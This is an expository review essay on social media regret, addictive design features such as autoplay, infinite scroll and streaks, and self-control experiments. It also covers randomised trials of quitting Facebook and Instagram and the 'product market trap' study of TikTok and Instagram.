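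People's later judgements aren't always better than their earlier ones. Someone may sensibly check whether a friend has posted news from hospital, find nothing, and regret checking. Cho and colleagues found that people regretted habitual checking when the accounts they followed had nothing new. A company could reduce this kind of regret by showing more recommended posts, but critics don't want that. A tired person at midnight may also feel the downsides of the evening more vividly than she remembers the fun.

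Ferguson suggests that people have learned their regret from public alarm. Guo and colleagues' participants, however, distinguished between messaging and browsing within the same apps. About 80% of the variation in Ahmed and colleagues' ratings was between sessions by the same person, and only 20% was between people. These results count against a general shame about social media, which should make people regret everything they do there about equally. They don't rule out a more specific shame, because critics also mainly target endless recommended video rather than messages to family.

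### What else the user could have done

Regret depends on the alternatives as well as the feed. In the economic theory that Cho and colleagues use, a person regrets a choice when the best alternative would have been worth more to her. Suppose half an hour of videos is worth 3 to a student. On a bus, where her best alternative is looking out of the window, worth 1, she doesn't regret watching. On the night before an exam, when revision would be worth 8, she regrets the same half hour. She would still regret it if the company doubled the value of its feed to 6.

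The evidence fits this account. Cho and colleagues' participants often said they regretted their use because they should have been studying, sleeping or talking to the people at their table. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was about 0.3 points higher for sessions between midnight and 10 a.m., after adjusting for session length. They also report that regret was 0.18 points higher after people switched from a work app, but the plausible range runs from −0.09 to 0.42, so there may be no effect.

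A high rate of regret among students may therefore reflect their deadlines as much as their feeds. Many of the people Ahmed and colleagues interviewed felt worst about sessions they had started to avoid a task, and they knew at the time that they were avoiding it. Without the app, some of them might have done the task, while others would have found another way to avoid it.

If a company's staff know that users regret watching videos at one in the morning and still leave autoplay on, the company may be exploiting weak self-control, even if its feed predicts users' tastes perfectly.

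Comparisons with other leisure would help show whether platforms are unusual. None of the three teams asked about an evening of television, a novel or a night in the pub. If people regret a quarter of those too, Cho and colleagues' 26.5% is no evidence of a special problem. Guo and colleagues come closest to a comparison. Their participants regretted opening their phones for entertainment, such as films, music or games, less than they regretted browsing social media. The low figure for Netflix in the Harris Poll is consistent with that finding. But people usually choose a film deliberately, and someone who picks up her phone to avoid work is more likely to open Instagram than to start a two-hour drama.

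The studies can't show that recommended posts cause regret, because people may turn to them when they are already bored, tired or putting something off. Guo and colleagues controlled for users' stated reasons and session length, but not for mood or what else people could have been doing. A platform could test this by removing recommended posts from the feeds of a random group of users for a few months, then asking both them and other users about regret.

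### When people have no regrets

Users regretted nothing in about three-quarters of the sessions that Cho and colleagues asked about. This is evidence in the platforms' favour, because users could easily have objected within minutes of using the app. A critic who says that these sessions were still bad for users needs evidence besides the users' own judgement.

Such evidence may exist, because people can only regret a loss they notice. Few people would regret reading the misleading posts that participants in the Max Planck Institute's experiment found insightful. Users also compare a session with the alternatives that come to mind, and it is easier to imagine having gone to bed than having used a better feed they have never seen. And someone like the student with the productivity videos may have no regrets because her feed has changed what she would regret.

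Asking users about one session at a time can also miss regret about the habit as a whole. Cho and colleagues' participants opened the four apps about 90 times a day on average. Each visit may be too short to seem worth regretting, even if the person would be appalled by the total.

Measures of regret can also be biased against platforms. All three teams asked people about sessions they had, but not about times they stayed away and missed an invitation or a friend's good news. The young adults in Whelan's study ranked not documenting their memories third among the regrets of their teenage years, and Cho and colleagues' participants found it rewarding to keep a record of daily life on Instagram.

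## Addictive design and failures of self-control

Researchers can compare what people do with what they would have chosen for themselves in advance, instead of asking them what they regret. But using an app for longer than planned falls well short of addiction, and it does not show that a particular feature of the app caused the extra use.

### Habits, lapses and addiction

A habit is something a person does repeatedly, often without deciding to. Someone who opens Instagram every night when she gets into bed has a habit, and may be happy with it. She has a self-control problem if she stays for an hour when that morning she would have chosen ten minutes. A person can also have a self-control problem without a habit, like a man who opens a video app only twice a year but watches all day each time when he meant to watch briefly.

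Psychologists generally call use problematic when it does some harm, but they draw the line in different places. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), considers a behaviour problematic when it causes suffering or affects work, studies or relationships. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* draws the line where habitual users begin to rely on the platform to manage stress or negative emotions. A nurse who scrolls to calm down after every shift might meet the second definition but not the first.

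Clinical addiction requires a cluster of symptoms. Esther Rincón, who studies psychology and technology, told Science Media Centre Spain that clinicians look for tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal (feeling irritable or low without it) and negative consequences. Rincón would start to worry about the woman who scrolls in bed if a night without Instagram left her restless. Many questionnaires also ask whether the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, causes conflict or draws them back after they try to stop.

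*Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, defines social media addiction as a disorder. That doesn't settle whether it exists, since the American Psychiatric Association did not recognise excessive gambling as an addiction until 2013.

Economists often use "addiction" more loosely than clinicians do, to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem. They can therefore find "digital addiction" in someone no clinician would diagnose.

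### Rational addiction and its rivals

Some economists deny that addiction has to involve a mistake. In Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), people know that using something now will make them want it more later, and they take this into account when they decide whether to use it. Suppose a man moves to a new town and joins its Facebook group. He knows that once he has made friends there, he will want to check it every day, and he decides that the friendships are worth it. His use climbs for a year and he would find it hard to stop, but he has the friends and the habit he expected when he joined.

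The theory can also explain behaviour that looks irrational. Becker and Murphy show that a small change in use can lead to a long increase or a rapid drop to zero, and that rational addicts may binge or quit abruptly. Heavy use and painful quitting therefore do not prove that someone has made a mistake.

The theory also predicts that people respond to future prices. A smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year should cut down now, to have a weaker habit when the price rises. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that smokers do respond to tax increases that have been enacted but have not yet taken effect.

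But smokers who lack self-control may look ahead too. Gruber and Koszegi changed the theory to include present bias, which makes people's preferences inconsistent over time. Their smoker wants to quit tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes would rather have a cigarette. In the revised model, smokers still react to future taxes, but they also harm themselves in ways they would have liked to prevent, so the implications for policy are very different. Gruber and Koszegi estimated that the best tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher than under rational addiction.

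People can also overuse something because they ignore how habits form. A student might keep to every plan she makes but plan badly, because she forgets that an hour of videos today will make her want more next week. Unlike a student with present bias, she would see no reason to restrict her future choices, because she doesn't expect her desire to watch to grow.

### A payment and a set of limits

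In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both problems in an experiment from March to July 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, using advertisements that did not mention screen time. An app called Phone Dashboard tracked participants' phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

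The researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to cut down. For three weeks, these people could earn $50 for each hour they took off their daily average, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 for every hour avoided. They learned about the payment three weeks before it began.

In a separate draw, 60% of participants were given the option to set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit on impulse. When time ran out, most people could "snooze" the limit to get more, though many had to wait first. The table shows the effect of each offer, measured against participants who did not receive it.

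| | Payment | Self-set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use while in force | −56 minutes (39%) | −22 minutes (16%) |
| Daily use in the three weeks after payment ended | −19 minutes | Limits still available |
| Daily use in the three weeks after that | −12 minutes | Limits still available |
| Daily use of other phone apps | No detectable change | +12 minutes |
| Daily use of the same services on other devices (self-reported) | −8 minutes | +4 minutes |

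People still used the apps less than the comparison group did after the payment ended, which is good evidence of habit. But the habit need not resemble a craving. Allcott and colleagues point out that online friendships fade when people neglect them, so someone who has been away for three weeks may have less to come back to.

On average, participants correctly predicted in surveys that the payment would reduce their use even after it stopped. But they hardly acted on this. According to the researchers' model, a fully forward-looking person would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payment began, to weaken the habit and make the paid weeks easier. In the second half of the waiting period, when preparation would have helped most, participants cut about 2 minutes a day. This is hard to reconcile with rational addiction, in which people act on what they foresee.

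### What the uptake of limits shows

Nobody paid participants to set limits on their phone use, but 78% of those who could do so still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks of the study. A person who can stop whenever she wants has little reason to restrict herself in advance, so most people who set limits probably expected that they would otherwise use their phones more than they wanted to.

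On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, although about two-fifths would give up nothing.

Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, whose surveys encouraged them to match the limits to their ideal screen time. But the limits were still cutting use by 19 minutes a day in the study's last week, six weeks after the final survey, which makes this explanation less likely. Others may have only wanted help keeping track of time. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and then one minute before time ran out, which would help someone who loses track of time even if she has no trouble stopping once she notices.

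Uptake shows that people are aware of a problem, but it is a poor measure of its size, because someone who doesn't realise that she overuses an app will not set a limit. Participants who received neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

People also snoozed the limits they had set themselves. Obeying every limit would have cut use across all apps by about 53 minutes a day from its starting level, but use of the six targeted kinds of app fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because of snoozing. Some of that snoozing was surely weakness, but some may have been sensible, such as to continue a long exchange with a friend in trouble.

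Before the study, only about 5% of participants had used an app to limit their phone use. The usual tools may be too easy to evade, or few people may be willing to set limits without a survey to guide them. Allcott and colleagues suspect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

### From 16% to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. The figure comes from a model that combines the results of the payment and the limits, not from an observed drop of that size.

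In the model, use builds up a stock of habit, which partly fades over each three-week period:

s(next period) = ρ × [s(this period) + x(this period)]

Here x is daily use, s is the stock of habit, and ρ is the share of the stock that survives. The rate at which the payment's effect faded implies a ρ of about 0.3. Each unit of habit then adds about 1.15 units of use. An extra minute a day therefore leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three weeks after that. If a person keeps up a level of use indefinitely, habit accounts for about 49% of that use.

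The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and the researchers assume that this is the direct effect of removing temptation. Using less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. The total long-run effect is:

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the original 153 minutes. In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the figure at about one-third.

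The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low, because people often snoozed them. They also assume that people respond linearly to prices and that habits fade at a steady rate, and these assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low.

The researchers' data also pose a problem for the model. If habits strengthen the effect of temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly over the twelve weeks. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits and payments. The experiment found the 16% reduction, while the 31% is a projection that depends on one of these explanations being right.

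The study also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more because of it. The participants were not typical of American adults, although adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics increased the estimate, as did most of the researchers' alternative calculations. The estimate is an average, and the effect varies widely between people. In one version of the model, removing temptation would reduce use by less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of people but by more than 100 minutes for 13%.

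A 31% drop in the use of these apps would mean a smaller drop in screen time, because people spent about half the time freed by the limits on other apps on the same phone. The loss to each person may also be small. Allcott and colleagues put it at about 22 cents a day, reasoning that people valued the extra minutes on the apps almost as much as what they would otherwise have done. Across 240 million American users, that still comes to about $19 billion a year, without counting any long-term effects.

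Like Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with conflicting preferences, the estimate assumes that the advance plan is what the person really wants. It also does not show which features are responsible. People fail to exercise, save and eat as they intend even when no recommender system is involved. Researchers have to change the design to find out whether it makes such failures worse.

### An addiction equation fitted to watch logs

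Other researchers have looked for addiction in platforms' own records. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted this equation to data from two sets of short-video users:

Preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a weighted total of earlier watching in the same session. The researchers measure preference as the estimated chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. If w is positive, people who have already watched more show a stronger preference for what they are watching now. The researchers found that w was positive in both datasets, which they take as evidence of addictive behaviour.

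A positive w has more benign explanations. Someone with a free evening will probably watch more videos and finish more of them. A feed may also improve during a session as the system learns what the viewer is in the mood for. Because T resets to zero after an hour's break, the equation can't detect a craving that lasts until the next day. With Xu and colleagues' settings, one or two videos make up nearly all of T.

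The data don't show what the viewers would have chosen in advance, so the equation can't separate a self-control problem from enjoyment. The researchers then trained a language model to imitate users, rewarding it for behaving as their equation predicts. In simulations with these artificial users, more varied recommendations reduced addictive behaviour. This result mostly shows what the equation implies, though a platform could test the idea on real people.

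### What happens without autoplay

Autoplay removes a natural point for viewers to decide whether to keep watching. On Netflix, the next episode begins after five seconds unless the viewer stops it.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested autoplay on 76 regular Netflix users in the United States. A randomly chosen half switched autoplay off for between 10 and 17 days, and the researchers compared all participants' viewing with their records for the previous six months. Before the study, participants watched about 50 minutes a day on average, in sessions of about 56 minutes.

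People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than those who kept it, and their sessions were about 18 minutes shorter. They took 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions did not detectably change, so autoplay seems to prolong sessions rather than bring people back sooner.

These are large effects, but the sample was small and the trial short. Both groups watched more than they had before the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, though the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and Netflix's records don't show whether anyone was awake, so some of the 21 minutes may have been time when participants were asleep.

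The experiment is clear evidence that autoplay increases use, but weaker evidence that it exploits people. Before the trial, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, with one not wanting to get out of bed to find the remote. About a third planned to leave it off, and one said that having to start each episode had made it easier to notice how many they had watched.

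Participants gave these answers without knowing how much less they had watched, and some might have changed their minds if they had. But starting the next episode takes one button press, so someone who is awake and doesn't press it probably did not want the episode very much. Autoplay may therefore add low-value viewing for some people while saving others a small nuisance. A company could serve both groups by asking new users which setting they want.

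### Infinite scroll, notifications, streaks and variable rewards

Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user approaches the bottom of the page, so she never has to decide whether to click for more. Autoplay also removes a stopping point, but with infinite scroll she still has to scroll to see each post. The Netflix figures therefore can't show how much time infinite scroll adds, and the Netflix researchers say its influence needs measuring. A platform could measure it by giving a random group of users a page break after every twenty posts while keeping the ranking the same.

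Notifications act as cues for a habit, bringing people back to an app rather than keeping them there. This is the reason for advice to switch them off, but a trial of that advice would have to count visits as well as minutes. Some people might check their phones more often without alerts, for fear of missing a message. Notifications can also support self-control, as Phone Dashboard's warnings were meant to do.

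A Snapchat streak counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures. The longer it runs, the more they lose by stopping, and each may carry on to avoid letting the other down. This pressure could bring a teenager back every day for a ten-second visit she doesn't enjoy, while barely changing her total time on the app. Reports of such pressure are a reason to test the feature, but they can't show how many visits it causes. A fair experiment would have to hide the count from both friends, because a friend who could still see it would keep prompting the other.

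Critics often compare feeds to slot machines. Psychologists have found that unpredictable rewards are especially good at keeping a behaviour going, and someone who pulls down a feed to refresh it may find ten new likes or none. But letters are unpredictable too, and so is any feed that depends on what friends post. The comparison suggests why people keep checking, but not how much of the checking is due to design. To measure this, a platform would have to change the timing of rewards without changing their number, for instance by delivering likes at random moments to some users and at six o'clock every evening to others.

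Designers can also add friction, meaning small obstacles that give people time to reconsider. Switching off Netflix's autoplay is a mild form. The limits in *Digital Addiction* were stronger, but they combined an obstacle with a plan the user had made in advance, so the 22-minute reduction can't be credited to the obstacle alone. Allcott and colleagues also randomly varied how long people had to wait after pressing "snooze", from zero to 20 minutes, but left the comparison for a separate paper. That comparison could show whether a longer wait helps people who have already set the same kind of limit.

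### Feeling addicted and being addicted

The researchers Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most heavy users mistake a habit for an addiction. They surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Of the respondents, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

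Anderson and Wood think news coverage helps explain the gap. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment with 824 daily Instagram users that tested whether the addiction label does harm. One group read that their use might be addictive, in language drawn from a US Surgeon General's warning, before answering questions about themselves. The other group answered the questions first. People who read about addiction first felt less in control and blamed themselves more. They also blamed the platform more, according to Nature Asia.

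Anderson and Wood worry that people who believe they are addicted will stop trying to change, when simple steps such as logging out or putting the phone out of sight might be enough. The experiment partly supports this worry, but it measured how people felt just after reading the prompt, not what they did in the following weeks. Nautilus reports that the label also increased people's desire to cut down. Whether the label does harm overall depends on whether the extra motivation outweighs the loss of confidence.

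The 2% figure is also uncertain because it represents only about eight people. Participants were 44 years old on average, and Martín-María would like to see the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón reports very serious cases in clinical practice, including children who are failing at school, although patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram. They usually have another problem as well, such as anxiety or depression.

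Estimates also depend heavily on how many symptoms a person must have to count as addicted. In *Digital Addiction*, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one sign of relapse, withdrawal or conflict connected with their phones. Counting everyone with one such symptom gives a far higher rate of addiction than requiring several. *Digital Addiction* also covered the whole phone, while the other study covered only Instagram.

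Many of the people who told Anderson and Wood that they were addicted to Instagram may have meant only that they used it more than they wanted to. The evidence from self-set limits suggests that plenty of people are right to think so. Anderson and Wood's survey therefore counts against the claim that clinical addiction is common among adult Instagram users, but not against the claim that many of them have a self-control problem.

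### Does addicting users wrong them?

Business ethicists have argued that when a company addicts its users, it wrongs them in three ways. One is that it harms them, because the hours they lose would have gone to sleep, study, exercise and friends. The ethicists argue that people need these things for a life with dignity and have a right to them.

On this view, the company also insults its users by making them help addict themselves. A recommender system learns from each user how to hold that user's attention for longer, whereas a cigarette stays the same however many a person smokes. The ethicists consider this worse than paternalism, because a paternalist at least cares what is good for people, while a company that uses someone's own behaviour to addict her treats her interests as if they didn't matter.

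Finally, the company exploits its users. Taking advantage of a weakness is wrong, on this account, when it is disrespectful. A basketball player who takes advantage of a defender's lapse in attention does nothing wrong, but addicted users are in an unusually weak position. A recovering gambler can stay away from casinos, but someone who has given up social media still needs the internet for work or school, and may face the old temptations there every day.

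The ethicists think that companies funded by advertising have a special incentive to do this, whereas a subscription service earns the same from a customer who watches one film a month as from one who watches every night. But Netflix has autoplay on by default, so subscription services can also have features that prolong use.

If addiction is rare, fewer people have this complaint, but it is no weaker for those who do. How far the argument extends to the much larger group who only spend longer on platforms than they planned is less clear. The harm to them may be slight, as the estimate of 22 cents a day suggests, and personalisation is not insulting in itself. A chess lover benefits when the system uses their behaviour to find better chess videos. Of the argument's charges, exploitation applies most easily to this group, because a company can profit from a weakness that falls short of addiction.

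Defenders can reply that social media also does a great deal of good by keeping families in touch and helping people organise. The ethicists answer that companies could provide these benefits without the addictive features. They are probably right about autoplay, because a viewer without it can still watch everything on Netflix. Personalised ranking is a harder case, because the same predictions that keep someone scrolling past midnight may also help show her the posts she is most glad to see.

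## Wellbeing, and why people stay on platforms they wish did not exist

People who spend longer on an app than they planned may still be happier with it than without it. To find out, researchers have to measure wellbeing separately from preferences. The two can differ even when people understand what they are choosing. For example, a woman whose brother is a soldier might read war news on Facebook every night. It makes her anxious, but she would rather know than not. If Facebook closed, she might feel better but lose something she wanted.

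Most experiments measure wellbeing through self-reports, such as how often people feel happy or anxious and how satisfied they are with their lives. These reports come close to measuring wellbeing if it consists in feeling good, but they leave a lot out if it also includes knowledge or friendship.

### Paying people to leave

Observational studies have consistently linked social media use with poorer mental health, but they can't establish causes, as *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* notes. Unhappy people may simply use social media more. Researchers can avoid this problem by paying randomly chosen users to leave.

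*Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, by the law professor Sunstein (2026), describes an experiment that Hunt Allcott and three other economists ran on Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections. The economists asked 2,743 users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median answer was $100. Of the 61% who would do it for less than $102, they paid a random group to deactivate. Those who did became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The improvement was 25% to 40% as large as the usual benefit of therapy.

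*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but unpaid academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The researchers recruited American adults who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

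After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. The researchers combined the three answers into one index of emotional state.

| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| New position of a user who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
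| Size compared with an average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |
| Daily time on the platform | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No detectable change |

These gains are small, equivalent on average across the two platforms and three questions to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In the same sample, Republicans reported a better emotional state than Democrats by 0.48 SD, eight times the effect of leaving Facebook. The Instagram result is also less certain. It would be significant on its own, but it missed the researchers' threshold once they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

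The timing could have made the estimates too low or too high. Participants got their accounts back on 4 November and answered the survey over the next two weeks, so some were partly describing days when they could use the platform again. On the other hand, the election was stressful, and people who stayed on the platforms felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around it than before or after, so leaving might help less in a quieter month. The researchers found no clear sign of this, though. Politically engaged people did not benefit significantly more than others.

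### Who gains, and what they do with the time

Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger adults. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. That result fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but Allcott and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, and the differences between the Instagram groups could be due to chance.

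Heavy users did not benefit detectably more than light users, even though they gave up more time. This is some evidence against the view that harm rises steadily with time spent.

About three-quarters of the time people saved on Facebook went to other phone apps, as did all of the time they saved on Instagram. Since Instagram users didn't spend less time on their phones overall, Allcott and colleagues infer that they felt better mainly because of differences between Instagram and the apps that replaced it. People in the 2018 experiment reported a larger shift to offline activities, but that experiment relied on participants' memories, whereas the later one tracked phone use.

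### Why reviews of the trials disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven other randomised trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average benefit, giving more weight to more precise trials, was 0.11 SD. Estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140. Trials this small often produce large estimates by chance, so the 2020 results are a better guide.

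Other reviews have found no benefit. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) combined studies of complete breaks from social media and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, whatever the length of the break, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*.

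These findings are compatible with a very small benefit. A simple trial would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. The largest of the seven other trials in Allcott and colleagues' comparison had 1,955 people in total. Combining trials helps, but a null result from several small trials is weak evidence against a benefit this small.

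Researchers also disagree about how long a break has to last. Chris Ferguson, who doubts that regret over social media means much, combined 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that the effect on mental health was indistinguishable from zero. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments by length and concluded that cutting down does help. A critic of Ferguson argues in *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* that withdrawal may make people in short trials feel worse, which would hide a later improvement.

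Withdrawal is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because longer trials also differ from shorter ones in other ways, including whom they recruit and what they measure. In Allcott and colleagues' comparison, the trial with the largest benefit lasted only a week, while their own much longer trial found a small benefit. A better test would randomly assign people in the same trial to breaks of different lengths.

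Results from the United States may not apply elsewhere. People use social media in similar ways around the world, but its links with how people rate their lives are stronger in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, according to the World Happiness Report (2026). *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* sets out a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut down on social media for two weeks, and to test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

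### What quitting can't show about design

Participants always know that they have quit. They may report feeling better because they expect to, or because they want to please the researchers. The 2020 study reduced this problem by giving everyone at least a week off, so both groups knew they were in an experiment about quitting. Some of the problem remained, because one group knew it had stayed away longer.

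People who accept payment to leave may also differ from those who don't. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, and only about 1 in 530 ended up in the main sample. The researchers adjusted for differences such as race, education and political party, but not for differences they had not measured. A disabled man who relies on a Facebook group for company might refuse any sum on offer, and quitting might harm him a great deal.

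An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. If leaving Facebook improved the emotional state of a fifth of users by 0.5 SD and worsened everyone else's by 0.05 SD, the average improvement would be 0.06 SD, even though most users would be better off staying.

The hardest problem for critics of engagement optimisation is separating the effects of ranking from everything else, because someone who quits a platform gives up the ranking, notifications, advertisements, arguments and friends all at once. Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to a quasi-experimental study that Allcott and colleagues discuss. Facebook had no news feed then, so ranking can't have been responsible. Students may have been comparing themselves with their friends, which doesn't require a recommender system.

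To isolate the effect of design on wellbeing, researchers would have to keep people on a platform, change one feature for a random group and measure wellbeing in both groups. The Netflix autoplay trial changed one feature in this way, but it mainly measured viewing.

The dispute over adolescent mental health has the same gap. The 2020 study included only adults, and research on teenagers often relies on correlations with time spent, which can't identify the features that matter. Other influences may also matter more than social media. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the World Happiness Report links a rise from low to high school belonging with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as that for a fall from high to low social media use. If these links are causal, even a very good redesign of social media would have modest effects.

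The kind of smartphone use may matter more than the total time. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, Bilston, Daniels and colleagues studied 190 people aged 18 to 24. Those who spent more time on social media and messaging apps were somewhat more anxious, but total smartphone time was not linked to anxiety. Time on these apps includes both watching recommended videos and texting friends, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of engagement ranking.

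### The price of a happier month

People who left Facebook for a month in 2018 fared better than those who stayed, yet they still wanted a median of $86 to stay away for another month, only slightly less than the $100 that people had wanted at the start. If leaving made them happier, it is puzzling that they wanted payment to do it again.

Sunstein suggests several explanations. People may have started from their earlier figure and adjusted it too little. They may not have noticed such a small improvement, or not connected it with leaving Facebook. They may also have been willing to give up a little happiness for something else. Those who left knew less about politics by the end, for instance, and some may have missed news of their families. If so, they were not making a mistake, because the wellbeing scores left out some of what they cared about.

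How much people appear to value a platform also depends on what they are asked. In a US survey by Sunstein, Facebook users said they would pay a median of $5 a month to use it but would want $99 a month to give it up. The low figure may mean that many people consider their time on Facebook wasted. Sunstein acknowledges that it may also be a protest at the idea of paying for something that has always been free.

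All these questions concern one person leaving while everyone else stays. Someone might want $86 to give up Facebook while her friends keep it, but would happily give it up if they all did.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; final version 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this possibility on American college students. Their main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

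The researchers first asked how much they would have to pay each student to leave the platform for four weeks while others stayed. Students made a series of choices between keeping their account and leaving for a given sum, which narrowed each student's price to within $20. A computer would then make a random offer to one student at each university. If the offer was higher than her price, she would leave and receive the full amount offered, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

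Students then considered what they would want if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and a shutdown, in which every participating student, including themselves, would leave. Those who preferred the shutdown then chose between it and keeping things as they were plus a sum of money. The amount they were willing to turn down showed how much the shutdown was worth to them.

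| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if other students had also been offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Preferred everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Most people who did not use TikTok also wanted a shutdown, and on average they would have paid $65 for it. This suggests that the platform harms people who do not use it.

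Sunstein compares staying on a platform you wish did not exist to going to a party. A woman might want to go if her friends are going, because staying at home would look unfriendly and she would miss a chance to strengthen her friendships. But she might be happier still if the host cancelled. Bursztyn and colleagues call this kind of collective trap a product market trap.

### One student's valuations

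Suppose a student's valuations match the averages for TikTok, and let a month in which none of the participating students uses it be worth $0 to her. She would pay $24 to have that month instead of an ordinary one, so using TikTok while the others do is worth −$24. She would want $55 to leave while the others stayed, so being the only one off it is worth $55 less, or −$79. If the others left, she would want $39 to join them, so being the only one still on it is worth $39.

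| | Other students use TikTok | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off using TikTok, by $55 if they stay and by $39 if they leave. But if everyone has the same valuations and reasons this way, they each end up at −$24, when they could have had $0 by all leaving. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

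She can therefore be worse off because TikTok exists, even if she has perfect self-control and knows exactly what the app does to her.

The table also shows why a friendly agreement to quit might not last. Once the others had left, a student would want to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that helping students coordinate would be enough. The only student on campus with TikTok might enjoy being the first to hear about new trends, since the rest of the world would still be using it. An effective agreement would need a way to stop people from returning.

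### How far to trust the valuations

No shutdown took place. The researchers said they would carry one out only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, which they never did. Students in the Instagram experiment on average put the chance of reaching that target at 45%, so most probably took the question seriously, but they were still valuing something they had never experienced.

The sample probably overstates how common the trap is. Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among those who agreed, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. The experiment also took place during the summer break, when students may value social media differently because they see less of one another.

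Some students may have wanted a shutdown because they dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can give up without feeling left out. On average, students wanted to be paid to accept a shutdown of map apps, so the questions don't automatically make people want to abolish things. But students valued map apps less when everyone would lose them than when only they would. General dislike of technology may therefore explain part of the result for Instagram, where the drop was significantly larger.

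Others may have wanted to protect their classmates. Bilston and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of young people said social media harmed their own wellbeing, but 32% thought it harmed people their age. The researchers tried to exclude this motive by telling students that the others would receive enough money to make up for their loss. But a student who thought her friends underestimated the harm might still have voted to protect them.

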